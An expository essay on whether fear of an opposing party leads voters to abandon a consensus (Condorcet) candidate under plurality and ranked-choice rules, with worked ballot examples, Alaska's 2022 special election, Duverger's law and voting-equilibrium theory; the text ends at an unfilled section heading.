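# Can fear of the other party keep a consensus candidate from winning? Strategic voting under plurality and ranked rules

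## The voting rules, the consensus candidate and voting against a party

Strategic voting means choosing a ballot for its likely effect on the result, given how one expects others to vote. Its most familiar form is voting for the "lesser evil", where a voter who dreads one party backs the candidate most likely to stop it instead of someone she likes better. Economists and political scientists study strategic voting as part of social choice theory, which deals with how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Much of that theory goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and political philosopher who proposed judging candidates by comparing them two at a time.

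In an election for a single office, a candidate who would beat each rival one-on-one can still lose. *Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) gives an example with three candidates. Red's supporters, 45% of the electorate, rank Purple second and Blue last. Blue's supporters, 30%, rank Purple second and Red last. The remaining 25% rank Purple first, Red second and Blue last. Both large camps prefer Purple to the other camp's candidate, so Purple would beat Red by 55 to 45 and Blue by 70 to 30 in two-candidate races. But if all three run, everyone votes for their favorite and the candidate with the most votes wins, Red takes the office and Purple comes last.

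Purple can lose without anyone voting out of fear. In the example, everyone votes for their favorite candidate, and Purple loses because few people put Purple first. Fear of the other party could help or hurt Purple, depending on who voters think can win. If Blue's supporters switch to Purple because they think Purple is the candidate who can beat Red, Purple wins with 55%. If everyone thinks the race is between Red and Blue, Blue's supporters stay with Blue, and Purple's supporters, who like Blue least, have a reason to switch to Red.

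### The same ballots under different rules

Under plurality voting, also called first past the post, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, even with well under half the vote. Most elections in the United States work this way.

Under instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate ranked on it. They repeat this until someone has a majority of the ballots that still rank a remaining candidate. Americans usually call the rule ranked-choice voting, and Australians call it preferential voting. Maine, Alaska and many American cities use it.

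A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a majority of voters prefers to each other candidate, head-to-head. Whether a candidate is a Condorcet winner depends on the voters' preferences, not on the voting rule. A Condorcet method is any voting rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

*Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of 480 ballots on which each of these three standards picks a different candidate. Fifty of the voters rank only one candidate, as real voters often do.

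| First choice | Full rankings | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 rank A, B, C; 130 rank A, C, B | 30 | 180 |
| B | 40 rank B, A, C; 120 rank B, C, A | 10 | 170 |
| C | 50 rank C, A, B; 70 rank C, B, A | 10 | 130 |

A wins under plurality, with 180 votes. Under instant runoff, C is eliminated first. Fifty of her ballots pass to A and 70 to B, while 10 name nobody else and drop out of the count, so B beats A by 240 to 230. C loses under both of these commonly used rules, but she is the Condorcet winner because she would win head to head against either rival. She beats A by 250 to 220, with her own 130 voters plus the 120 who rank B, C, A. She beats B by 260 to 190, with her own 130 plus the 130 who rank A, C, B. (The article prints 230 for B, but the ballots add up to 190.)

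A is last in 190 complete rankings, B in 180 and C in only 60. McCune and colleagues consider A a polarizing candidate, with both the most first places and the most last places.

Some electorates have no Condorcet winner. Foley and Maskin give an example in which 35% of voters rank x, y, z, another 34% rank y, z, x and the remaining 31% rank z, x, y. One majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x, forming a cycle in which each candidate loses to one of the others. Such cycles are rare in practice. Foley and Maskin report a Condorcet winner in all but two of 185 American ranked-choice elections up to 2022 in which nobody had a majority of first choices, and in all but one of 155 comparable elections in New South Wales. Both advocate Condorcet voting, and they caution that some of those ballots may have been strategic and that the voting rule may have affected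 who ran.

The rarity has a good theoretical explanation. Suppose the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favorite in either direction. Then the favorite of the median voter, the one in the exact middle of the electorate, beats any candidate further right in a head-to-head vote. More than half of voters have the median voter's favorite or someone further left as their own favorite, and they all prefer that candidate to the challenger. The same reasoning applies to any challenger from the left. The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948, and it is why discussions of the Condorcet winner so often turn into discussions of the political center. But in an electorate that leans heavily one way, the median voter's favorite may not be a centrist by national standards.

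### Sincere ballots, strategic ballots and compromising

A sincere vote names the voter's favorite under plurality and lists the candidates in the voter's true order of preference under a ranked rule. A strategic vote is one the voter picks for its likely effect. The most important kind here is compromising, which means voting for a candidate other than the favorite, or ranking that candidate first, to stop a worse one.

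Under plurality, A is about to win the 480-ballot election with 180 votes to B's 170 and C's 130. Seventy of C's supporters rank A last. If eleven of them switch to B to stop A, B wins by 181 to 180, and those eleven get their second choice instead of their third. Their switch cuts C's total to 119, which makes C, the Condorcet winner, look even less likely to win. The 120 voters who rank B, C, A also put A last, and they could stop A if 51 of them switched to C. But anyone who had seen only a poll of first choices would conclude that B was the candidate to rally behind.

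Under instant runoff, the same ballots would elect B, the worst outcome for the 130 voters who rank A, C, B. If 26 of them compromise by putting C first, the first-choice totals become 154 for A, 156 for C and 170 for B. A is eliminated, and C, the Condorcet winner, beats B by 260 to 190.

Alaska voters had a similar option in August 2022, in a special election for the state's US House seat. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, won under instant runoff against two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, although Begich would have beaten either opponent head to head. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) count 34,078 voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third. If 5,400 of them had ranked Begich first, he would have won, and they would have got their second choice instead of their last. Compromising can therefore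 help a candidate in the middle as well as hurt one, because it moves votes toward whichever acceptable candidate seems able to win.

Whether a voter gives up on her favorite depends on strategic fear and a viability belief. Strategic fear is the wish to stop the worst candidate when that matters more to her than which of the others wins. Without it, she has little reason to give up on her favorite. A viability belief is her estimate of which candidates are in contention for first place, which she needs to decide which candidate to support instead.

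### Three meanings of "consensus candidate"

People use "consensus candidate" in at least three senses. It can mean the Condorcet winner. It can mean the candidate with the highest total satisfaction, if one could measure how satisfied each voter would be with each candidate and add up the figures. It can also mean the candidate whom the fewest voters reject.

Suppose 100 voters score three candidates from 0 to 10. Of these voters, 51 give X 10 points, Y 8 and Z 4; 39 give X 0, Y 10 and Z 4; and the other 10 give X 0, Y 0 and Z 4. X is the Condorcet winner, because 51 voters prefer X to Y and the same 51 prefer X to Z. Y has the highest total, with 798 points to X's 510 and Z's 400. Z is the only candidate who receives no zeros.

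These differences come from how strongly voters feel about the candidates, and they disappear if voters can only approve or disapprove of each one. *Single-Winner Voting on Matchings* (2026) includes a short proof of the main step, that a candidate then wins or ties every head-to-head comparison exactly when no other candidate has more approvals. The candidate with the most approvals then also has the fewest disapprovals.

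Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, gives a condition under which majority rule and total satisfaction still agree when feelings come in degrees. The condition uses each voter's satisfaction with one candidate minus her satisfaction with another. The sign of the median difference shows which of the two a majority prefers, and the sign of the mean difference shows which has the higher total satisfaction. If the two signs match for every pair of candidates, a Condorcet winner exists and also has the highest total. The signs do not match for X and Y above, where the median difference is 2 points in X's favor and the mean is 2.88 points in Y's.

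Pivato proves that the signs will almost certainly match in a large electorate if voters' satisfactions are independent draws from certain well-behaved distributions, such as the normal. This result is reassuring for ordinary politics, but less so for an electorate in which a bare majority mildly prefers a candidate whom a large minority detests. Party hostility could plausibly produce such an electorate.

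*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) gives the example of a ten-member committee in which six members favor option A, four favor B, and all ten like option C almost as much as their favorite. Most people would call C the consensus. But A beats C by six votes to four, so A is the Condorcet winner, and the six have an incentive to block C if the fallback is a majority vote. Few candidates for public office could pass Heitzig and Simmons's own test for a potential consensus, which requires that everyone like the option at least as well as a lottery that picks a randomly drawn member's favorite, and that someone like it better.

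The voting rule partly determines which kinds of candidates an election favors. *Who's favored by evaluative voting?* compared France's two-round system with rules under which voters grade every candidate, using an experiment with 2,340 participants during the 2012 French presidential election. The two-round system favored "exclusive" candidates, who stir strong feelings, while grading favored "inclusive" ones, who draw support from a large part of the electorate.

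From here on, "consensus candidate" means someone who would beat each rival head-to-head and whom most voters find acceptable. C in the 480 ballots is a reasonable example because she beats both rivals and few voters rank her last. However, rankings don't show whether a voter finds their second choice nearly as good as their first or barely tolerable.

### Hostility to a party and votes against it

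Negative partisanship is hostility to a party that affects how a person votes, independently of any attachment to another party. A person can strongly oppose one party without feeling attached to any other. Walder and Strijbis (2022), in *Negative Party Identification and the Use of Party Cues*, describe it as wanting a party to lose, the opposite of a supporter's wish for a party to win.

Researchers disagree about how hostile to a party someone must be to count as a negative partisan. For some, a poor opinion of the party's record, leaders or policies is enough. Others reserve the term for people who see opposing the party as part of who they are. Areal (2024), in *Beyond disdain*, treats negative partisanship as having both components and argues that surveys should measure them separately.

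The usual survey questions do not do that. Many researchers ask people to rate each party from 0 (dislike) to 10 (like), or ask whether there is a party they would never vote for. Walder and Strijbis asked Swiss respondents to rate themselves from strong opponent (0) to strong supporter (10) of each of five parties, and counted scores below 5 as negative. Areal points out that a person may say they would never vote for a party because it has no chance of winning. Researchers studying strategic voting could then mistake a judgment about the party's chances for hostility toward it.

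Areal instead asks people whether they agree with statements such as "It makes me angry when people speak positively about this party." Of the 1,781 Germans he surveyed around the 2021 federal election, 86% named a party they disliked, while only 54% identified with any party. Areal concedes that naming a disliked party is a low bar, but 76% also accepted the label "anti" followed by the party's name. Anger was less common, and about 47% of those who named a disliked party disliked it strongly but did not agree that praise for it made them angry. Intense dislike and a hostile identity therefore overlap, but researchers can learn rather little about the identity by measuring only dislike.

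Affective polarization, by contrast, is the gap between a person's feelings for her own side and her feelings for the other. Researchers commonly measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral, and subtracting one rating from the other. A voter who rates her own party 90 and the other party 30 has a gap of 60, and so does a voter who rates them 60 and 0. The first is very fond of her own party and fairly cool toward the other, while the second is only mildly warm toward her own and loathes the other.

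That contrast matters for negative voting, which Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2021), in *Negativity and Political Behavior*, define as a choice driven more by negative attitudes toward the opposing party or candidate than by positive attitudes toward one's own. Negative voting is an act, whereas negative partisanship is an attitude. *Voting against or against voting?* (2025) distinguishes it from disenchantment with elections and associates negative voting with political dissatisfaction combined with continued belief in the electoral process.

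The simplest way to measure negative voting is to ask voters whether they voted more for their candidate or more against the opponent. The same two researchers did this for *The Electoral Consequences of Affective Polarization?* (2022), in a survey of 1,064 Americans after the 2020 US presidential election. Of those who had voted, 30.2% said their vote was more against the opponent. This answer was more common among Joe Biden's voters (39%) than among Donald Trump's (18%). Trump was then in office, and incumbents seem to attract negative votes generally.

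Only 15% of strong partisans said they had voted against someone, compared with 37% of weak partisans and more than half of independents and people who only leaned toward a party. Strong partisans also disliked the other side, but they liked their own candidate enough to describe their vote as one in favor. Negative voters differed chiefly in feeling nearly neutral toward the candidate they chose. Many people in a country can therefore be affectively polarized without regarding their votes as negative.

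A negative vote isn't necessarily a strategic one either. In the second round of the French presidential election of 2002, left-wing voters voted for Jacques Chirac, whom they called a crook, to keep out Jean-Marie Le Pen, whom they called a fascist. Their votes were negative but sincere, since only two candidates remained and these voters did prefer Chirac. To compromise, a voter must give up a third candidate whom they like better. The 30.2% from 2020 is therefore not an estimate of how many Americans deserted a favorite, because nobody asked them whether they had one.

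The suspicion that fear keeps consensus candidates out of office combines two claims. The first is that a candidate who would have beaten every rival head-to-head loses because enough voters fear the other party and believe that only their own side's leading candidate can stop it. Evidence for this claim has to show that fear changed the result, because a consensus candidate can also lose when everyone votes sincerely, as Purple and C do. The second claim is that excluding the consensus candidate leaves a contest between two parties whose supporters dread each other, which deepens the dread and makes the next consensus candidate easier to exclude. The first claim could be true without the second, and party hostility could grow for reasons that have little to do with the voting rule.

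## How plurality voting can exclude a candidate whom most voters prefer

Purple and C lost because they had few first choices. Under plurality, strategic voting can also defeat a candidate who is the first choice of a clear majority. Suppose 100 voters choose among three new candidates, again called A, B and C. The table shows how satisfied each voter would be, from 0 to 9, if each candidate won.

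| Group | Voters | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-first | 15 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| B-then-A | 36 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| B-then-C | 24 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| C-first | 25 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

B is the first choice of 60 voters. Head to head, she beats A by 85 to 15 and C by 75 to 25. She also has the highest total satisfaction, with 685 points to A's 423 and C's 417, and nobody ranks her last. Voters are almost evenly divided over which of the other two is worse, with 51 ranking C last and 49 ranking A last.

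If everyone votes sincerely, B wins with 60 votes. But if everyone believes that only A and C have a chance, the B-then-A voters vote for A to stop C, and the B-then-C voters vote for C to stop A. A wins by 51 to 49, and B gets no votes.

No voter can get a better result by switching alone. If one B-then-A voter returns to B, A still beats C by 50 to 49. If two return, A and C tie at 49. If three return, A falls to 48 and C, whom those three voters dread, wins with 49. If all 36 return, C still wins, with 49 votes to B's 36 and A's 15. A's campaigners can tell the B-then-A voters that a vote for B helps C, and they will be right as long as no one else changes their vote.

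The B-then-C voters can return to B without making the result worse for themselves, but even if all 24 do so, A still wins with 51 votes to C's 25 and B's 24. Someone who saw only the original count of 51, 49 and 0 would conclude that B had no supporters and would have no reason to treat her as a serious candidate next time.

### How the chance of a tie guides a vote

*A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) defines this kind of situation precisely. Voters choose their ballots based on how much they like each candidate and how likely they think each pair of candidates is to be in contention for victory. Their choices are in equilibrium if the resulting election justifies those beliefs. In the example, voters believe that A and C are the contenders, so they vote in a way that makes this true.

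One ballot can change the winner only if two candidates are tied or nearly tied for first place. Let p(AB) be the chance that A and B tie for first place, and define p(AC) and p(BC) in the same way. Three-way ties are rare enough to ignore. A voter who ranks B first and A second can then compare her two reasonable options, voting for B or voting for A, with abstaining.

- **A vote for B** gains her 1 point if A and B tie, because she gets 9 instead of 8, and 9 points if B and C tie. Its expected value is p(AB) + 9·p(BC).
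- **A vote for A** gains her 8 points if A and C tie, but costs her 1 point if A and B tie. Its expected value is 8·p(AC) − p(AB).

(Strictly speaking, a ballot can either break a tie or create one. Each is worth half as much as these figures suggest, and the two halves add up.)

She should therefore vote for B only if

2·p(AB) + 9·p(BC) > 8·p(AC).

Myerson and Weber also restrict what voters can believe about ties. Messner and Polborn (2011) explain in *Miscounts, Duverger's Law and Duverger's Hypothesis* that if one candidate gets fewer votes than another, voters must think the weaker candidate is far less likely than the stronger one to tie with any third candidate. So when voters expect B to finish last, p(AB) and p(BC) are tiny compared with p(AC), and a voter who ranks B first and A second votes for A.

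### What fear adds

The formula makes it possible to vary fear separately from belief. Suppose B-then-A voters come to dread C, so that their satisfaction if C wins falls from 0 to −F. Stopping C is now worth F more points, whichever candidate does it, and the condition for voting for B becomes

2·p(AB) + (9 + F)·p(BC) > (8 + F)·p(AC).

Suppose a voter puts the chance of an A–B tie at 10 in a million, an A–C tie at 4 in a million and a B–C tie at 2 in a million. These beliefs would be reasonable if A were slightly ahead of B, with C further back. When F is 0, the left side is 38 and the right side is 32, so she votes for B. When F is 10, the left side is 58 and the right side is 72, so she votes for A. She switches from B, the consensus candidate, to A when her fear, F, passes 3.

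If B is slightly ahead of A instead, a B–C tie has a chance of 4 in a million and an A–C tie only 2 in a million. The B-then-A voters stay with B however much they dread C, and the A-first voters now face the dilemma. By the same calculation with A and B swapped, they switch to B once F passes 3, so the same amount of fear now gains the consensus candidate some votes.

As F grows, a possible tie between A and B matters less, because the difference between those two candidates becomes trivial next to the prospect of C. The difference between 9 + F and 8 + F also becomes trivial, so the choice comes to depend on whether p(BC) or p(AC) is larger, that is, on whether B or A is more likely to be tied with C. Fear makes voters follow their beliefs about viability more closely, but it doesn't determine which candidate they desert. At any level of fear, a B-then-A voter deserts B only if she thinks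 A is more likely than B to be tied with C.

In a large election, even a mild fear of the other party can be enough to make voters abandon a consensus candidate. If a voter thinks an A–C tie is thousands of times as likely as any other tie, she should vote for A even if she only mildly prefers A to C. Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Group-based Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, point out that the intensity of voters' preferences does not affect equilibrium behavior in large elections in models of this kind, where each person considers only the effect of her own ballot. They consider this a weakness of such models, since evidence and common sense both suggest that intensity matters.

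So B's exclusion requires that nearly everyone believe she can't win and have some preference between A and C, but it doesn't require strong hostility between the two camps. Such hostility matters more when voters are unsure who the contenders are, because it can then lead people to abandon a favorite they would otherwise have voted for.

### Three races that sustain themselves

The race between A and C is only one of three two-candidate equilibria in this electorate. Voters could equally well settle on either of the other pairs.

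| Expected contenders | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | A 51, C 49 | A |
| A and B | B 85, A 15 | B |
| B and C | B 75, C 25 | B |

B wins in two of the three cases, and some voters vote strategically in each. When A and B are the contenders, the 25 voters who rank C first vote for B to stop A. When B and C are the contenders, the 15 voters who rank A first vote for B to stop C. B loses only if voters see A and C as the contenders.

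The method behind the table is general. Duggan and Sekiya (2008), in *Voting Equilibria in Multi-candidate Elections*, note that one can pick any two candidates and have each voter vote for whichever of the two she prefers. With at least three voters, none of them indifferent between any two candidates, the result is an equilibrium in which nobody votes for her least favorite candidate, even if both chosen candidates are unpopular.

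A more demanding definition of equilibrium does not necessarily get rid of the bad race. Messner and Polborn required a pattern of voting to remain an equilibrium even when officials fail to count each ballot with some very small probability. They found that exactly two candidates then receive votes. But the only candidate they could rule out as a winner was the Condorcet loser, the one who would lose to each other candidate head-to-head, which is C in the example.

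Messner and Polborn set aside elections in which one candidate is the first choice of a majority, as B is here, but their reasoning still applies. Suppose a B-then-A voter knows that the other ballots are 50 for A and 49 for C. If officials lose just one of A's ballots, her vote for A breaks a tie. A vote for B would matter only if they lost nearly every ballot cast for A and C, so she should vote for A.

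Voters can work out the answer without any beliefs about the contenders in one case, when more than two-thirds of them agree on the worst of three candidates. Messner and Polborn cite this result, which is by Amrita Dhillon and Ben Lockwood. Since voting for one's least favorite candidate never helps, everyone can work out that this candidate will get less than a third of the vote and cannot win. Everyone then chooses between the other two, and the one preferred by a majority wins. Of the 100 voters, 51 rank C last and 49 rank A last, so both fall well short of two-thirds. This reasoning therefore can't help B win when the electorate is divided into two camps of similar size, each dreading the other's candidate.

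Bouton and Ogden add that almost any candidate can be a serious contender in such models, even one whom every voter ranks behind some other candidate. Taken literally, the theory permits very bad results but gives no estimate of how often they happen. That depends on how voters come to believe that particular candidates can win. Myerson and Weber therefore distinguish campaigning meant to change voters' opinions of the candidates from campaigning meant only to change their beliefs about the candidates' chances. In the example, B doesn't need to change voters' opinions of the candidates.

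The equilibrium also relies on some uncertainty about the result. If everyone knew that A would win by 51 to 49, no single vote would matter, and anyone who found voting even slightly inconvenient would stay home. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions* (Desmedt and Elkind, 2018) analyzes elections in which voters know one another's preferences, voting is slightly inconvenient and people may abstain. It shows that, if nobody randomizes, an equilibrium must end either in an exact tie or in victory for a candidate whom everyone ranks first. The 51–49 result is neither, so it makes sense only if voters think a tie is possible or would vote anyway out of duty or habit.

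### Duverger's law

The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the 1950s that plurality elections tend to produce two-party systems, a claim now known as Duverger's law. He gave two reasons. The "mechanical" reason is that small parties win a smaller share of the seats than of the votes. The "psychological" reason is that a third party's supporters come to see their votes as wasted and switch to what he called "the less evil of its two adversaries". Henry Droop, an English writer on elections, had made the second point around 1870, when he observed that people waste their votes unless they vote for one of the two parties with a real chance of winning.

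Palfrey (1989), in *A Mathematical Proof of Duverger's Law*, turned the psychological reason into a theorem. In his model, each voter knows her own preferences and how common each kind of preference is in the population, but not the preferences of any other individual. She treats the other voters as independent draws from that population. Nobody votes for her least favorite candidate. Palfrey proved that, apart from some exceptional cases, the expected vote share of the third-placed candidate shrinks to zero as the electorate grows.

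The proof depends on how quickly some ties become less likely than others as the number of voters grows. Suppose each voter independently has a 40% chance of voting for the leader, a 35% chance of voting for the runner-up and a 25% chance of voting for the third candidate. With 100 voters, the leader is about 16 times as likely to tie for first with the runner-up as with the third candidate. With 1,000 voters, the leader is more than 100 million times as likely to do so. For the third candidate to tie with the leader for first, she must catch up and the runner-up must fall back, and both become much less likely with more voters. A supporter of the third candidate therefore does better to vote for whichever of the top two she prefers, even if only slightly. Each supporter who does this leaves the third candidate further behind.

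The third-placed candidate in the theorem is the one whom people expect to come third, whether or not she is popular. Palfrey found the same three two-candidate equilibria as in the table above. He acknowledged that his model doesn't explain where the expectations come from, and suggested past results, polls and media commentary as sources.

Palfrey's version of Duverger's law supports the claim that plurality voting eliminates candidates whom voters consider weak, but not the claim, sometimes attributed to the law, that it eliminates candidates who are actually weak. In the example, the eliminated candidate can be one whom 60% of voters like best.

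### When three candidates keep their votes

The main exception to Palfrey's theorem occurs when two candidates are tied for second place. Their supporters can't tell which of the two has the better chance of beating the leader, so neither group has a clear reason to switch to the other's candidate.

Palfrey thought India fitted this description. The Congress party had long dominated elections there, facing several smaller opponents of roughly equal strength that never combined. The political scientist William Riker, whom Palfrey cites, described Congress as a consensus party with a central position and wide appeal. If he was right, plurality voting had kept a consensus party in power. Riker's explanation was that strategic voting is futile against a clear Condorcet winner, because its opponents could not win even by uniting behind one challenger.

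The political scientist Gary Cox studied such exceptions more systematically in *Strategic Voting Equilibria under the Single Nontransferable Vote* (1994), which examines districts where each person casts one vote and several candidates win seats. He found that in the most natural equilibria, the number of candidates who receive votes is one more than the number of seats, which gives Duverger's two when there is a single seat. He also identified equilibria, called non-Duvergerian, in which more candidates keep their votes. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt 2004) describes how these work. Just enough supporters of the second-placed candidate switch to the third to bring the two almost level. The remaining supporters of both then stay, because either candidate might be the one to tie with the leader.

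The 100 voters can reach such an equilibrium, but B still loses. Suppose all 24 B-then-C voters return to B, along with one of the B-then-A voters, while everyone else votes as in the A–C race. A then leads with 50 votes, and B and C have 25 each. The B-then-A voters can split between B and A only if they are all exactly indifferent between the two votes. By the formula above, with p(BC) close to zero, this requires a tie between A and B to be four times as likely as a tie between A and C. In a large electorate, very small differences between B's and C's expected votes can produce such a ratio, but equally small changes can destroy it. Bouton and Ogden note that researchers often consider such equilibria unreasonable and unstable.

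Real elections often fit neither pattern. Myatt discusses the 1970 US Senate election in New York, which James Buckley, a conservative, won with 39% of the vote. Two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, received 37% and 24%. Buckley beat Ottinger by 116,958 votes, so Ottinger would have won if about 8% of Goodell's 1.43 million voters had switched to him. Goodell was too far behind Ottinger to fit Cox's equilibrium, which requires the two to be level, but most of his voters stayed with him even though Palfrey's theorem predicts that they would desert him.

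Myatt blames the assumption that everyone knows the state of the race and knows that everyone else knows it too. Palfrey's enormous ratios depend on this assumption. If 1,000 voters all know that the candidates' support is 40%, 35% and 25%, the third candidate has practically no chance of a tie for first. But a voter unsure of those percentages must allow that the third candidate may really be second. When voters instead learn about the race from their own conversations and imperfect reports of polls, Myatt finds a stable equilibrium in which only some of them vote strategically and all three candidates keep some support.

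If voters are unsure who the contenders are, B is less likely to lose all her supporters. But she still has to finish first, and the B-then-A voters know that if only a few of them return to her, C may win.

### Escaping the bad race together

In all these models, each voter takes everyone else's vote as given. But 85 of the 100 voters prefer B to A, and any 51 of them could elect B by voting for her together, whatever the others did. Because they could overturn the result to their own benefit, it looks less secure than it does when each voter is considered alone.

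Sertel and Sanver (2004), in *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners*, studied which candidates can win in a strong equilibrium, a set of ballots in which no group of voters, whatever its size, can make all its members better off by changing their votes. Their theorem covers any voting rule that treats all voters alike and elects a candidate whom more than half the ballots put first, including plurality and instant-runoff voting. When the number of voters is odd, the candidates who can win in a strong equilibrium are exactly the Condorcet winners. When the number is even, a candidate who beats every rival head-to-head can always win in one, and a candidate who loses to any rival never can, but the theorem doesn't settle whether a candidate who ties some rivals and loses to none can win.

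The reasoning for plurality is short. If a majority prefers some rival to the winner, that majority can vote for the rival and elect her. So a winner who is safe from every group must not lose to anyone head-to-head. Conversely, suppose everyone votes for the Condorcet winner. The people who would rather have some particular rival are a minority, and they can't outvote the rest. In the example, A's victory fails the test, while both of the races that B wins pass it. (When there is no Condorcet winner, no strong equilibrium exists, because some majority always wants to overturn the result.)

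Strategic voting can thus elect B if voters can organize, and she can win with fewer than 51 votes. If 18 of the B-then-A voters and 16 of the B-then-C voters return to B, she gets 34 votes, while A and C get 33 each. No smaller group from those two camps can elect her. All 34 would be voting for their favorite candidate, so none would have a reason to switch back once the others had moved.

This is hard to achieve because the 34 voters come from two camps that currently vote against each other, and they have to move at the same time. If the 18 move and the 16 do not, C wins with 49 votes, and the 18 get the candidate they like least. The 16 take no such risk, because A, whom they like least, is already winning. They gain even if the plan fails in this way, since they like C nearly as much as B. A B-then-A voter may therefore wonder whether the people urging her to return to B intend to vote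 for B themselves. C's keenest supporters would also have good reason to urge her to do so, because C wins if only three voters leave A.

Suppose the 36 B-then-A voters act as a bloc and must decide whether to return to B without knowing whether the 24 B-then-C voters will. If they stay with A, they get 8 points for certain. If they return to B, they get 9 points if the others do too, but 0 if the others don't, because C wins. Returning to B is therefore worthwhile only if they think the probability that the others will join them is above 8/9, or about 89%.

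The more the B-then-A voters fear C, the less willing they are to gamble on B, although nearly everyone would be better off if the gamble succeeded. If C's victory is worth −F to them, they must be more than (8 + F)/(9 + F) sure that B would win with their support for the gamble to be worthwhile. That is about 95% when F is 10 and 99% when F is 91. An individual who is already convinced that the race is between A and C would vote for A at any level of fear, but fear can decide whether a bloc that could change the race tries to do so.

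Messner and Polborn (2005), in *Robust Political Equilibria under Plurality and Runoff Rule*, consider a more realistic kind of coordination than Sertel and Sanver do. Each group of voters who rank the candidates in the same order has a leader who shares that ranking. The leaders can talk before the election but can't sign binding agreements. Each leader then recommends a candidate to the group's members, who follow the advice. An agreement counts only if no leader would gain by breaking it.

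Under these conditions, being the Condorcet winner does not always guarantee a win. A candidate is sure to win if she has what Messner and Polborn call a strategic majority, meaning that more people rank her first than prefer any given rival to her. B has one, because 60 people rank her first, while only 15 prefer A to her and only 25 prefer C. Purple, the compromise candidate between Red and Blue, does not, because only 25% of voters rank Purple first and 45% prefer Red to Purple. So the guarantee covers a consensus candidate who has lost her supporters to strategic voting, but not one who was the first choice of few voters.

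Sertel and Sanver give a small example of how an agreement to switch votes can fail. Three voters choose among x, y and z by plurality, and z wins any tie. The first voter ranks them x, y, z, the second y, x, z and the third z, x, y. The Condorcet winner is x. Suppose all three plan to vote for y. The first and third voters both prefer x to y, and could elect x by switching together. But if the first voter switches to x, the third can get z elected by voting for z, because each candidate then has one vote and z wins the tie. That is the worst result for the first voter, who foresees it and stays with y. As a result, y wins even though two of the three voters prefer x.

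Bouton and Ogden also let groups act together, and they too find that how strongly voters feel then matters. In their main model, a majority prefers two candidates to a third but disagrees about which of the two is better. Members of the majority are more likely to vote for their own favorites, and so split the vote, when they see a large difference between the two, when they don't much mind the third candidate, and when the third has fewer supporters. When they strongly dread the third candidate, one part of the majority is more willing to vote for the other part's favorite. Which part does so is uncertain only when the third candidate is a serious threat and the majority is evenly divided. If one of the majority's two candidates is clearly stronger, groups are less likely than individuals acting alone to unite behind the weaker one.

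How well this works in practice depends on whether the groups exist. The B-then-A voters would need leaders whom they trust and who share their ranking, and those leaders would need credible contacts among the B-then-C voters. Neither A's party nor C's has an interest in helping its voters leave, although parties are the obvious organizations to coordinate them. B's campaign could try to bring the two groups together if it can first persuade each that the other will join.

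## How voters decide which candidates can win

B is the favorite of 60 of the 100 voters, and she loses only if voters believe the race is between A and C. They could get that belief from public polls, the previous result, the candidates' party labels, or friends and neighbors. These sources differ in accuracy, but whether voters share them matters at least as much. Everyone can see a published poll and knows that other people have seen it too, whereas a voter who talks to her neighbors doesn't know what other voters have heard from theirs.

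### How repeated polls break up a three-way race

Suppose Left, Middle and Right compete under plurality. Right is the first choice of 40% of voters, Left of 30% and Middle of 30%. Left's and Middle's supporters all rank Right last, while Right's supporters prefer Middle to Left. In head-to-head contests, Middle would beat Right with 60% of the vote and Left with 70%, so Middle is the Condorcet winner.

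If everyone believes that Left and Middle are exactly tied, their supporters have no reason to switch, and Right wins with 40%. This is one of Cox's three-candidate equilibria. Fey proved in *Stability and Coordination in Duverger's Law* (1997) that such equilibria are unstable. They require extreme coordination, and any variation in voters' beliefs leads toward a race between two candidates. Polls can move voters toward such a race in stages, because each poll records the switches that the previous one caused.

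Suppose there is a series of polls, and after each one, enough of the weaker challenger's supporters switch that the gap between Left and Middle triples, until that challenger has no supporters left.

| Poll | Right | Left | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| 3 | 40% | 39% | 21% |
| 4 | 40% | 57% | 3% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% | 0% |

After the first poll, Left looks slightly more likely than Middle to tie with Right, so Middle supporters who like Left almost as much switch to Left. The second poll shows a wider gap, so supporters with a somewhat stronger preference for Middle switch too. After the third, only Middle's most devoted supporters stay, and Left overtakes Right.

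Right's supporters could have prevented this by all moving to Middle after the third poll. She would have won with 61%. But Right still led that poll, so they had no reason to abandon their candidate. After the fourth poll it was too late, because Right's and Middle's voters together made up only 43%.

The first poll may have been wrong. If Left and Middle are exactly level, a random sample of 1,000 people will show one of them ahead by two points or more about four times in ten. If the same error had favored Middle, the series would have ended with Middle beating Right by 60 to 40. Fear of Right makes the other two camps unite in either case, but whether they unite behind the consensus candidate depends on chance.

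A two-candidate race does not break down in the same way. If a later poll mistakenly showed Middle at 3%, she still wouldn't look likely to tie for first, so nobody would have a reason to go back to voting for her.

Accurate polls can also harm a consensus candidate. An accurate poll puts Purple third, behind Red and Blue. If Purple's supporters, who prefer Red to Blue, abandon Purple in the same way, Red ends up with 70%. In *Coordination via Polling in Plurality Voting Games under Inertia*, Reyhani, Wilson and Khazaei model a sequence of polls among voters who are unsure how accurate the polls are. In some special cases, the process amounts to a voting rule closely related to instant runoff, which would also eliminate Purple first.

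### Private impressions and partial desertion

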